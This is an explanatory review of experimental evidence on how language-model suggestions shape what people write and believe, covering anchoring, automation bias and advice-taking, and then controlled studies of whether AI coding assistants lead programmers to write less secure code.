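# How language-model suggestions affect what people write, believe and overlook: the experimental evidence

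## What is a suggestion effect, and what could cause one?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting likely next words. People use them to write code, draft messages, answer questions and check documents. In most of these uses, the model produces a suggestion and a person decides what to do with it. A suggestion effect is a change in that person's output, judgment or belief caused by the model's suggestion. What people produce can differ from what they believe. For example, a writer may accept a suggested sentence without believing it, and a programmer may pass on a flaw from the assistant while sincerely thinking the code is safe.

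A suggestion effect is the difference between what a person did after seeing a suggestion and what the same person would have done without it, or after seeing a different one. Nobody can observe both, so experimenters assign people to conditions at random and compare the groups. The effect can be an improvement, as when a suggestion corrects a mistake.

### Forms of assistance

An inline suggestion is model text that appears at the cursor, where the writer can accept, edit or ignore it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built an assistant that makes such suggestions using GPT-3, a now-outdated OpenAI model. When a writer paused for 750 milliseconds, the editor requested a continuation, which began to appear letter by letter about 1.5 seconds after the pause. Pressing the tab key accepted one word at a time. The writer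 doesn't have to request a suggestion, so it can arrive while they are still thinking about what to write.

With a chat answer, the person asks the model a question, reads a complete reply and carries some of it over into their own work. No key press records what they took, so the influence is harder to trace. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compares the advice people wrote about a dilemma with messages from their own conversation with a model, and with messages from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The second comparison shows how much resemblance the topic alone would produce. The dilemma itself strongly shaped the advice, but people also used language from their own conversation.

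With a full draft, the model writes the summary, report or classification, and the person reviews it. Someone writing with inline suggestions has usually started to form a view before the model's text appears, and someone using a chat has at least framed a question. A reviewer may have done neither, and nothing in the draft indicates what it leaves out.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a final judgment too close to a value or answer seen first. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10, and 45 among people who got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy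 did not reduce the effect.

The usual measure of such a pull is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). It is the difference between two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* applies the same formula to shoppers. Suppose one group of managers hears that a project might take 100 days, another hears 20 days, and their median estimates are 60 and 40. The index is (60 − 40) / (100 − 20) = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 20 / 55, or about 0.36. That is near the bottom of the typical human range, which Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives as 0.3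 to 0.6.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move toward a better answer and stop too soon. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) argued that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who believes a river is between 2,000 and 4,000 kilometers long and starts from 8,000 would then settle near 4,000.

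Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that this explanation doesn't account for why anchors also work when they are already plausible. In an earlier experiment, suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 moved people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900, even though someone who starts inside the plausible range doesn't need to adjust to reach it. Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor, which they call selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines it being about that long and thinks of the north-south extent of the United States. Asked about 200 miles, the same person might think only of Louisiana. Those thoughts are still in mind when the person estimates the river's length.

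They tested this on 32 students, some of whom judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 meters, or than 25 meters. The students then estimated either its height or its width. If the number alone caused the effect, switching from height to width should not matter. But across the gate and a second landmark, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, and by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. With about eight people in each condition, though, this is weak evidence for a theory.

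Later research has cast doubt on both accounts. FORRT, a project that catalogs replications, lists a failed attempt to reproduce a key selective-accessibility result, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard the selective-accessibility theory as refuted. They also tested the insufficient-adjustment theory. If people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave their answers closer to the anchor, but four preregistered studies with 898 people did not find this. In the study on river lengths, estimates averaged 1,567 kilometers higher after high anchors than after low ones, and a two-minute limit did not significantly widen the gap. One weakness is that people under the limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried.

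Others think both processes are real. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people do adjust away from anchors they are given, but that uncertainty about which direction to adjust hides this. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked eye movements in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. They found that pupils widened more when anchors were further from the truth, and interpreted this as the effort of adjusting. They also found that people given an anchor spent less time looking at the relevant material, and interpreted this as selective search. Both interpretations are indirect, since people can look at material briefly without being selective. The evidence that anchoring occurs is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

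Of these mechanisms, only anchoring predicts that a number shifts people's estimates toward it even when everybody knows it is random, such as the result of spinning a wheel. Most model suggestions are not numbers, however. A paragraph or a function has no scale to adjust along, so the adjustment account of anchoring fits text only loosely, while the selective recall account carries over more easily.

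### Automation bias

Automation bias is following a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The subjects were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but imperfect, and students without it outperformed those who had it.

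Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Automation bias predicts that people with an automated monitor will overlook problems that unaided people catch when the monitor raises no alarm. This prediction is distinctive because a missing alarm gives people no value to anchor on, no candidate answer, no argument and no polished prose.

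*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and traced the omission errors to the aid rather than to general complacency. People also performed modestly better with the aid on all the events where the automation made no error. Whether such a tool does net harm therefore depends on how often it fails and on what else people have to do. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency occurs when people are handling several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who neglects a usually reliable monitor to fly the plane may be dividing their attention sensibly.

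### Mechanisms that depend on the text

Early stopping is ending the search for alternatives at the first acceptable candidate. For example, a programmer who needs a way to store passwords sees a suggestion that runs and never thinks of another. Unlike anchoring, this mechanism implies a threshold. A suggestion just good enough to pass should end the search, and one that plainly fails should not affect it.

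Attention steering means that a suggestion determines which considerations a person examines at all. Suppose a model suggests a sentence about remote work saving commuting time. The writer disagrees, deletes it, and spends the next paragraph arguing about commuting. The other mechanisms move people toward what the suggestion asserts. Attention steering would change what people write about even if they reject the assertion, and their overall opinion might not change.

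Self-perception is inferring one's own opinion from what one has just written or done. Jakesch and colleagues propose that it could be how accepting suggested text changes people's attitudes, especially when they have no firm views. For example, someone who has posted that social media brings people together may later conclude that this must be what they think. If self-perception is the cause, then among people who read the same suggestions, only those who have to work them into a post should change their attitudes. A test of this has to assign the writing at random, because people who already agree with a suggestion are more likely to accept it.

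Persuasion by argument happens when a suggestion changes someone's mind by supplying information or reasons. If this is the cause, removing the reasons while keeping the conclusion should remove the effect, and strong reasons should have a larger effect than weak ones. Jakesch and colleagues also predict that the writer's opinion would shift gradually as arguments accumulate, rather than from the first sentence. This kind of influence need not be an error, since people ought to update their beliefs when they learn something new.

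Finally, people may accept a suggestion because of its fluency, taking ease of reading or a confident tone as a sign that it is correct. An experimenter could isolate this effect by keeping the content the same and varying only the polish or the expressed certainty. Any difference in acceptance would then be due to that change, but it would count as a bias only if the model's tone were unrelated to its accuracy.

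These processes can occur together. A single accepted sentence may contain a real argument, lead the writer to stop looking for others, and become part of a text from which they later infer their own opinion.

### Justified reliance

People may also follow a model because its answers are usually better than their own. This reliance is justified, and it isn't a bias even when it leads them to accept some errors.

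A hypothetical reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. An adviser is right 90% of the time, but the reviewer cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Over 100 questions, the reviewer gets 90 right by always accepting the adviser's answers and 70 by never accepting them. A mix of the two is also worse than always accepting. For example, accepting 90 answers at random and working out the other 10 alone gives 81 + 7 = 88 correct answers. The reviewer therefore does best by accepting everything, including all ten of the adviser's errors.

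Disagreeing with the adviser does not reliably help the reviewer catch the adviser's errors either. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. Still, the reviewer working alone would have correctly answered seven of the ten questions on which they passed on the adviser's errors. An experimenter who looked only at those ten questions would see a person following wrong advice every time, and might well diagnose automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of errors made with computer support and so lead to ineffective remedies.

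The example depends on the reviewer having no way to spot the errors. If the reviewer could spot them in ten seconds by opening a cited document, accepting everything would no longer be the best policy. A claim of bias therefore needs evidence that people neglected a usable signal they could have checked with reasonable effort. Justified reliance can also be tested for, since people should follow advice more as the adviser's accuracy rises relative to their own, and less as it falls.

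Researchers measure how far people follow numerical advice using the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 80 and settles on 50 has a weight of (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

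People thus rely more on advice that seems better, as justified reliance predicts, but they tend to rely on it too little. Averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, so it would be reasonable to move about halfway toward a comparable adviser's estimate, but people typically move less. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with human and AI advisers, participants' forecasts after receiving advice were more accurate on average than their first ones in every block. When participants saw two AI recommendations, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

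An average weight can hide how a person uses advice. Someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In their experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of two colors with a machine's recommendation, and a simple averaging model described their behavior best. In other tasks, weights have clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1.

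The ratio also cannot separate sensible advice-taking from anchoring. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* measures anchoring by asking for an estimate before and after showing the person an anchor computed from the first estimate. It then divides the shift by the distance from the first estimate to the anchor, which is in effect how the weight of advice is calculated. A ratio of 0.25 shows an error if the number was random, but may show too little adjustment if the number came from a good forecaster.

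### What each comparison identifies

Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't measures the effect of the whole tool. The assistant gives people suggestions, but it also changes how much they type, how fast they work and perhaps how careful they are. This design suits practical questions, such as whether programmers with an assistant write less secure code. The result is specific to the model tested, because a later model with fewer flaws could reverse it even if people treated suggestions the same way.

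Content manipulation gives everyone the assistant and varies only what it suggests. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, inserted hidden instructions telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. The interface and the effort of using it are the same for both groups, so a difference between them comes from the content. That difference overstates the effect of either slant alone. If one slant raises support by 0.2 points on some scale and the other lowers it by 0.2, the groups differ by 0.4. A third group without an assistant, which this experiment included, helps separate the two effects. The slants also bring different arguments and topics, so the comparison alone can't show whether persuasion, attention steering or self-perception caused the difference.

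Experimenters can measure how much people's accuracy depends on the model's by comparing their results with correct and wrong suggestions. The reviewer who always accepts would score 100% on questions with correct suggestions and 0% on the rest, even without any bias. The reviewer scores 70% unaided, so a correct suggestion raises the score by 30 points and a wrong one lowers it by 70. If 90% of suggestions are correct, always accepting them gives a net gain of 27 − 7 = 20 points. If the experimenter makes half the suggestions wrong, it gives a net loss of 20 points. Whether a study finds that an assistant helps or harms accuracy can therefore depend on an error rate that the researchers chose, and participants used to a better tool may have no chance to learn that this one is less accurate.

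The remaining comparison varies whether people see the suggestion before or after forming their own judgment. The information is the same either way, so somebody who simply weighed it all would reach the same judgment in both orders. Anchoring on the suggestion, early stopping and attention steering all predict more influence when the suggestion comes first, because they act on thinking that has not yet happened. But people who answer first have also done more work, and they may anchor on their own answer. A difference between the orders shows that timing matters, but not which order produces the better-weighted judgment. Researchers also need an outcome they can measure in both orders, such as final accuracy or agreement with the model. They cannot use weight of advice, because it requires a first estimate, which people who see the suggestion first have not made.

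## Do people write less secure code with an AI assistant?

A program can work and still contain a security flaw. A programmer who runs the code can see that it fetches the right customer's record, but not that an attacker could use it to fetch everyone else's. Programmers can therefore easily accept a suggestion without noticing its flaw. Researchers can measure these flaws fairly objectively, because experts can check the finished code against lists of known weaknesses.

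The earliest evidence came from audits, in which researchers prompted an assistant themselves and examined its output. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, then running on OpenAI's Codex model, 89 scenarios that carried a high risk of security weaknesses. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. That figure depends on the choice of scenarios, since another audit, which used general programming problems, flagged weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers, according to *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022). *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that by 2024 a review of 19 studies had found broad agreement that models produce unsafe code despite attempts to prevent it.

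An audit measures the quality of an assistant's suggestions. It can't show how they affect the finished code, because programmers edit and reject suggestions and also introduce flaws of their own. Sandoval (2026) draws this distinction between what a model generates and what people ship after working with it in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*. Unaided programmers don't set a high standard for comparison. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password. The developers often stored it insecurely, despite saying they were confident in their approach. Researchers therefore need a comparison group without an assistant to find out whether using one makes code less secure.

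### Five security tasks with Codex

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 47 people to write code with or without an AI assistant running on Codex. The assistant went to 33 people, and the other 14 worked without it. About 85% of the participants were students, and the rest were professional programmers. People with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and could copy the answers into their code, which is closer to using a chat than to getting inline suggestions. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours. Everyone knew that the problems were related to security.

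Two raters judged the security of every answer. The table gives the share of participants in each group whose answer was fully secure.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
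| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group was also less likely to write correct code. In the encryption task, 67% of them did, compared with 79% of the unassisted group. In the database task, the figures were 52% and 64%.

Some of the flaws came directly from the answers people copied. In the signing task, the assistant often used code libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant received such an answer, used the error messages to identify a missing line, tested whether the code worked and submitted it. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked that a file's address began with the name of the permitted folder. This check doesn't account for symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to files somewhere else.

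### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Perry and colleagues concluded that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Their statistics support this less firmly than it sounds.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one regression, controlling for people's programming experience, whether they were students and whether they had taken a security class. The coefficient for having the assistant was −0.63, with a standard error of 0.331 and a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This is an odds ratio of about 0.53, meaning that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. If half of the unassisted answers were secure, about 35% of the assisted ones would be. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with a very large harm but also with none. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis includes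 five answers from each person and the researchers describe no adjustment for that.

In separate regressions for each of the five tasks, the smallest p-value for the assistant's effect was 0.018, for encryption. A correction for multiple testing requires the smallest of five p-values to be below 0.01, so none of the effects is statistically significant after correction.

The significant results come instead from simpler tests of one outcome per task. The outcome is the share of insecure answers for encryption, the share of secure answers for signing, and the mishandling of symbolic links for the folder task. Perry and colleagues describe a correction for multiple testing only for the regressions.

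The outcome for the database task is SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker type a command into a form field and have the database carry it out. Perry and colleagues report the flaw in 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the unassisted group, with a p-value of 0.041. However, their breakdown of the answers classifies 21% of the unassisted group's answers as insecure on this task, and SQL injection is the only criterion for that category. The unassisted group had 14 people, so the two figures correspond to one person and three people. If three is correct, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

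The signing result is similarly fragile. Three unassisted people and one assisted person gave a secure answer. If one of the three unassisted people had made a mistake, the p-value would have been about 0.15 instead of 0.039.

Still, the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. This tool probably made people's code less secure on tasks like these, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

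### Confidence and trust

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. The gap also appeared among people whose answers were insecure. In the encryption task, they rated their answers' security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not. Having the assistant therefore affected what people believed about their answers, though its suggestions may not have been the cause. People may have taken a working answer from the assistant as a sign of security, or they may have felt surer because the task had gone more smoothly.

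Among assisted participants, those with insecure answers reported more trust in the assistant. In the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. In the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0. However, the averages for secure answers come from only four people in the folder task and one in the signing task. Participants also gave these ratings after finishing, so someone who already knew about symbolic links could have seen the flaw in the assistant's code, fixed it and then reported low trust. Prior knowledge would then explain both the secure answer and the distrust. Consistent with this, people without security experience directly copied 22% of the assistant's outputs in the encryption task, compared with 9% for people with it.

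### Students writing C

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can cause serious flaws. Half of the students had inline suggestions from an earlier Codex model. The students worked on their own computers for up to two weeks and could use the web.

Of the 105 people randomly assigned to a group, only 58 submitted code, 29 in each group. After a loss of 45%, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. If struggling students were more likely to give up when they had no assistant, the remaining unassisted group would be stronger than the assisted one, which would make the assistant look worse than it was. Students who found the suggestions frustrating could also have left, which would make the assistant look better than it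 was.

Finding no difference between two small groups in an ordinary test doesn't show that they are the same. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine for checking that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. They assumed that the assisted group's rate of severe bugs was more than 10% higher than the other group's, then checked whether the data contradicted this. The p-value was 0.04 for all functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that compiled, and 0.06 for those that also passed basic tests. The second result just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it covers the code that people would be more likely to use.

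These tests compare severe bugs per line, and the assisted students wrote more lines, 281 on average against 248. Per compiling function, the assisted students had about 6% more severe bugs than the others (2.21 against 2.09). Which group looks better therefore depends on whether bugs are counted per line or per function, although the difference is small either way.

The researchers also traced 564 bugs in the assisted students' programs to their origins. The students had written 63% of the bugs themselves, 16% were in suggestions they accepted unchanged, and 20% were in suggestions they edited. These three sources made up 60%, 16% and 18% of the lines of code, so suggested lines were about as likely to contain a bug as lines the students wrote. The two kinds of lines aren't directly comparable, though, because students chose which suggestions to accept and may have wanted help with different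 parts of the program.

The researchers traced whether one bug appeared first in users' code or in Codex's suggestions. A program with this bug stores the location of an item's name instead of copying the name, then keeps using that location after releasing the memory. The bug affected 24 assisted users. For 17 of them, it appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their code, and one of these users received it 69 times and accepted it five times. The other seven wrote it first, and five of them later received suggestions containing it. Codex continues the code already written, so its suggestions can repeat a user's own mistake.

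However, the order of events does not show what caused the bug. One of the 17 accepted none of the suggestions that contained it, but still had two instances of it in their finished code. Unassisted students also made the mistake, though less often.

Sandoval and colleagues also had the model write whole programs without human help. The five programs they audited had 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, almost the same as the unassisted students' 2.09. Students could therefore have relied heavily on this model's suggestions without their code becoming much less secure, so the result doesn't show that they were careful with those suggestions.

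### Later studies with Copilot

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to write secure solutions to two problems in C. Each person solved one problem with Copilot and the other without it. The researchers scored each working solution from 0 to 100 based on how many of about a dozen possible weaknesses it avoided.

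On the easier problem, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Copilot's effect was not significant on either problem (p = 0.44 and 0.36). Asare and colleagues interpret the higher median on the harder problem as a possible security benefit, because people struggling to get any solution may stop thinking about security while the model's suggestions stay the same. Of the 17 people with working solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it. They accepted about 84% of the suggestions, so the lack of a clear effect wasn't due to people ignoring the tool.

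Codex is long out of date. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Copilot running on GPT-4o, which newer models have also since replaced. Each of 44 professional freelance developers did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants access without revealing the user's password. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be evaluated for both function and security.

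In the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers (91%) produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) without it. Copilot also cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. Everyone completed the connection task, but those with Copilot took 14 minutes instead of 26.

Neither group produced a fully secure solution, so the assisted group could not have done worse on that measure. In the connection task, 19 of 22 unassisted developers and 18 of 22 assisted ones allowed outdated security protocols, and nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate. In the OAuth task, every program the researchers analyzed lacked standard protections against both forged requests and stolen login codes.

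Copilot doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked, and all of them were insecure. A company that deployed every working program would have ended up with twice as many insecure ones, a practical risk that the rates of flaws don't show, even though Copilot hadn't made the typical program less secure. With more time, though, the developers without Copilot might have finished their programs too.

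Copilot was also capable of better suggestions than most people got from it. Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of them had copied the phrase from the task description. The two who raised it deliberately did so in different ways:

- One asked for a security review of working code, received several recommendations and stopped without acting on them.
- The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, and its first answer contained all three of the flaws found in the connection task. When the developer asked it to check its work, it corrected the most serious one, which was accepting any certificate at all.

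Mousavi and colleagues then added a request to 38 of the saved conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. In the connection task, Copilot fixed outdated protocol settings in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. In the OAuth task, it did not mention either of the two missing protections. Some of the flaws in people's code therefore arose because they hadn't asked for security improvements, but this model left others unfixed even when asked.

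Most developers still believed their work was secure. Across the two tasks, developers recognized their own solution as insecure in eight cases without Copilot and three with it. This is consistent with the overconfidence Perry and colleagues observed, but the effect of Copilot was not significant.

Paying for a better tool may not help much either. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 159 freelance developers to use the paid version of Google's Gemini, the free version or no AI. Developers with the paid version didn't write significantly more secure code than those with the free one, nor did they trust the tool significantly more.

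### Deliberately insecure suggestions

When people with an assistant write worse code than people without one, the suggestions may have been bad, or people may have checked them less carefully than their own work. Oh and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by controlling what the tool suggested. They divided 30 professional developers into three groups of ten, spreading each company's staff and the security experts evenly across the groups. One group had a tool that wrote code on request, another had a tool that completed lines as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. The developers did not know that the researchers had set up both tools to suggest specific flaws in three Python tasks.

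| Flaw in the finished code | Code on request | Line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The clearest evidence of a suggestion effect is the use of the weak encryption mode. Eight of the 10 people in the request group used it, and all eight had taken it from the tool. Only one of the nine people without a tool chose it. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even in groups this small (p ≈ 0.005).

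Tracing a flaw to the tool doesn't show that the person would have written secure code without it. In the request group, all nine flawed SQL queries contained the suggested code, so a researcher who looked only at those programs would blame the tool for every one. Yet nine of the ten people without a tool made the same kind of mistake. The suggestion determined which flawed code people used, with no visible effect on whether they used flawed code. The same caution applies to the experiment by Perry and colleagues, who used screen recordings to trace mistakes to their sources. The assistant contributed to 73% of assisted people mishandling symbolic links, but this includes people who would have mishandled them anyway.

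In Oh and colleagues' study, everyone with a tool had one that gave flawed suggestions, so the comparison combines the effect of the suggestions' content with the other effects of having a tool. A group that received secure code from the same tool would have shown how much of the gap was due to content. It would probably also have shown that suggestions can improve people's work, at least on the database task, where people did so badly alone.

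Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, but among those with a tool, the experts were not reliably better at avoiding the flaws. Several told the researchers that they had concentrated on getting the code to work because time was short. However, there were only four experts per tool.

One developer described something like early stopping. She used the request tool for the first two tasks, then avoided it for the third and wrote secure code. She explained that if she went straight to the tool, "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to ...". The other mechanisms are harder to identify in these results. People who accept insecure code may be showing automation bias, or they may be relying sensibly on a tool that usually works. Sensible reliance is a less complete explanation in Perry and colleagues' signing task, because people could have checked the library's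 documentation, which included a warning.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement among these studies may be due to chance. Perry and colleagues' interval runs from severe harm to no harm, and the study by Asare and colleagues was too small to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Neither estimate clearly contradicts the small difference Sandoval and colleagues found.

The programming language also matters. In the one C task that Perry and colleagues set, slightly more people wrote secure code with the assistant than without it, though the researchers regard the result as inconclusive. The two studies therefore agree on C. Sandoval suggests that both groups write so many bugs in C that a difference between them can be hidden, and that a web task, where injection flaws are more common, could reverse his result. But in the SQL task that Oh and colleagues set, nearly everyone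 without a tool also wrote an injection flaw. The effect of an assistant probably depends on how often people get a particular task right by themselves, which varies within a language as well as between languages.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily lead to less harm. Perry and colleagues used a more powerful version of Codex than Sandoval and colleagues did, yet found more harm. The effect depends on how the model's answers compare with what the same people would have used otherwise, which was often something they found on the web.

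An AI assistant can make code less secure by displacing a better source, even if people examine its suggestions as carefully as they examine web pages. Oh and colleagues observed this happening. Without an AI tool, most developers searched for how to encrypt data in Python. Four of them found the same page, which had a secure example, and others followed official documentation that recommended a secure mode. In the command task, eight developers were safe because they left a setting at its default without thinking about it. Most of the developers who could request code used the tool instead of searching. Those with line completion usually searched the web first and pasted in what they found, so the insecure suggestions often never appeared. Perry and colleagues suspect the same displacement in their folder task, where some people discovered the secure method while searching.

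This could explain why the two tools that wrote code on request appeared to do more harm than the inline ones. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants, so the form of assistance may not be the reason.

The studies also measured security differently. Sandoval and colleagues counted severe bugs per line, Asare and colleagues counted how many possible weaknesses a program avoided, and Perry and colleagues sorted whole answers into categories. A suggestion that introduces one serious flaw while preventing two minor ones would look harmful on one measure and helpful on another. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, blame such inconsistent methods for much of the disagreement between studies.

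They recommend analyzing security only in code that works, so that a program gets no credit for being safe because it does nothing. But this can introduce bias. In the OAuth task, twice as many people produced working code with Copilot as without it. If Copilot mainly helped weaker programmers get their code working, a comparison of working programs includes those programmers in the Copilot group but only stronger ones in the other group. Asare and colleagues also scored only working solutions, and they discarded 7 of the 25 for the harder problem. It would be better to report both the security of the working code and the share of everyone in each group who wrote code that both worked and was secure.

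### From writing code to reviewing it

In most of these experiments, people wrote at least part of the code themselves. Newer tools can write whole features from a short instruction, so the programmer mainly checks the result. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about this change and watched 14 of them complete a task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that assistants postpone security thinking rather than remove it. Engineers may consider who should have access to a function as they write it by hand, but when they request one, they tend to describe only what it should do and consider access while reviewing the code, if at all.

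None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it at length in the interview. Two caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack he had not considered. The two had entered the profession at different stages in the spread of AI tools, and one had only about a year and a half of experience. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and habits of checking mattered more than seniority, though two people are very little evidence for that.

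One engineer said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted to overlooking things and no longer reading line by line. Another accepted the model's code in the session but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

The study had no group without an assistant, so the sessions cannot show that Gemini caused anyone to neglect security. Programmers neglected it before these tools existed. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, a 2017 laboratory study, none of the developers who were not prompted about security thought they needed to store passwords securely. They thought about function first, much as the engineers did when writing their prompts. The interviews make it plausible that an assistant leads programmers to consider security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, but testing this would require comparing when similar programmers consider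 security with and without an assistant.

A model's suggestions may also draw a programmer's attention toward security risks, as well as away from them. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 102 that mentioned security. In 69 of these, ChatGPT mentioned it without a direct request, though often only as a general reminder. In 14 of the 69, the developer then asked more about it. One developer, after a warning about SQL injection, asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with a safer kind of query. The developers who followed up may already have been interested in security, so the figures don't measure how often such reminders change what people do.

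## Do slanted writing assistants change what people write and believe?

Researchers can have people write about social media using assistants that lean in different directions, then compare what they write and what they later say they believe. They can't check these opinions against a list of known flaws, as they can with code.

### How the researchers set the slant

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant saw a mock Reddit discussion and answered the question "Is social media good for society?" in at least five sentences. The researchers chose this topic because it is easy to discuss and not so controversial that entrenched views would interfere. They had 507 people write unaided, 508 with an assistant that favored social media and 491 with one that criticized it.

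Both assistants ran on text-davinci-002, then OpenAI's most powerful version of GPT-3. At first, the researchers set the slant with a single hidden instruction before each person's text. But in early tests, when a writer argued strongly for one side, the model's continuations agreed with the writer instead of following the instruction. The researchers therefore added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence that explained the view the researchers had chosen.

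An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to keep to one side. If it leans slightly one way by default, its suggestions would probably show that lean most before the writer has taken a position, and less as the model continues in the writer's direction.

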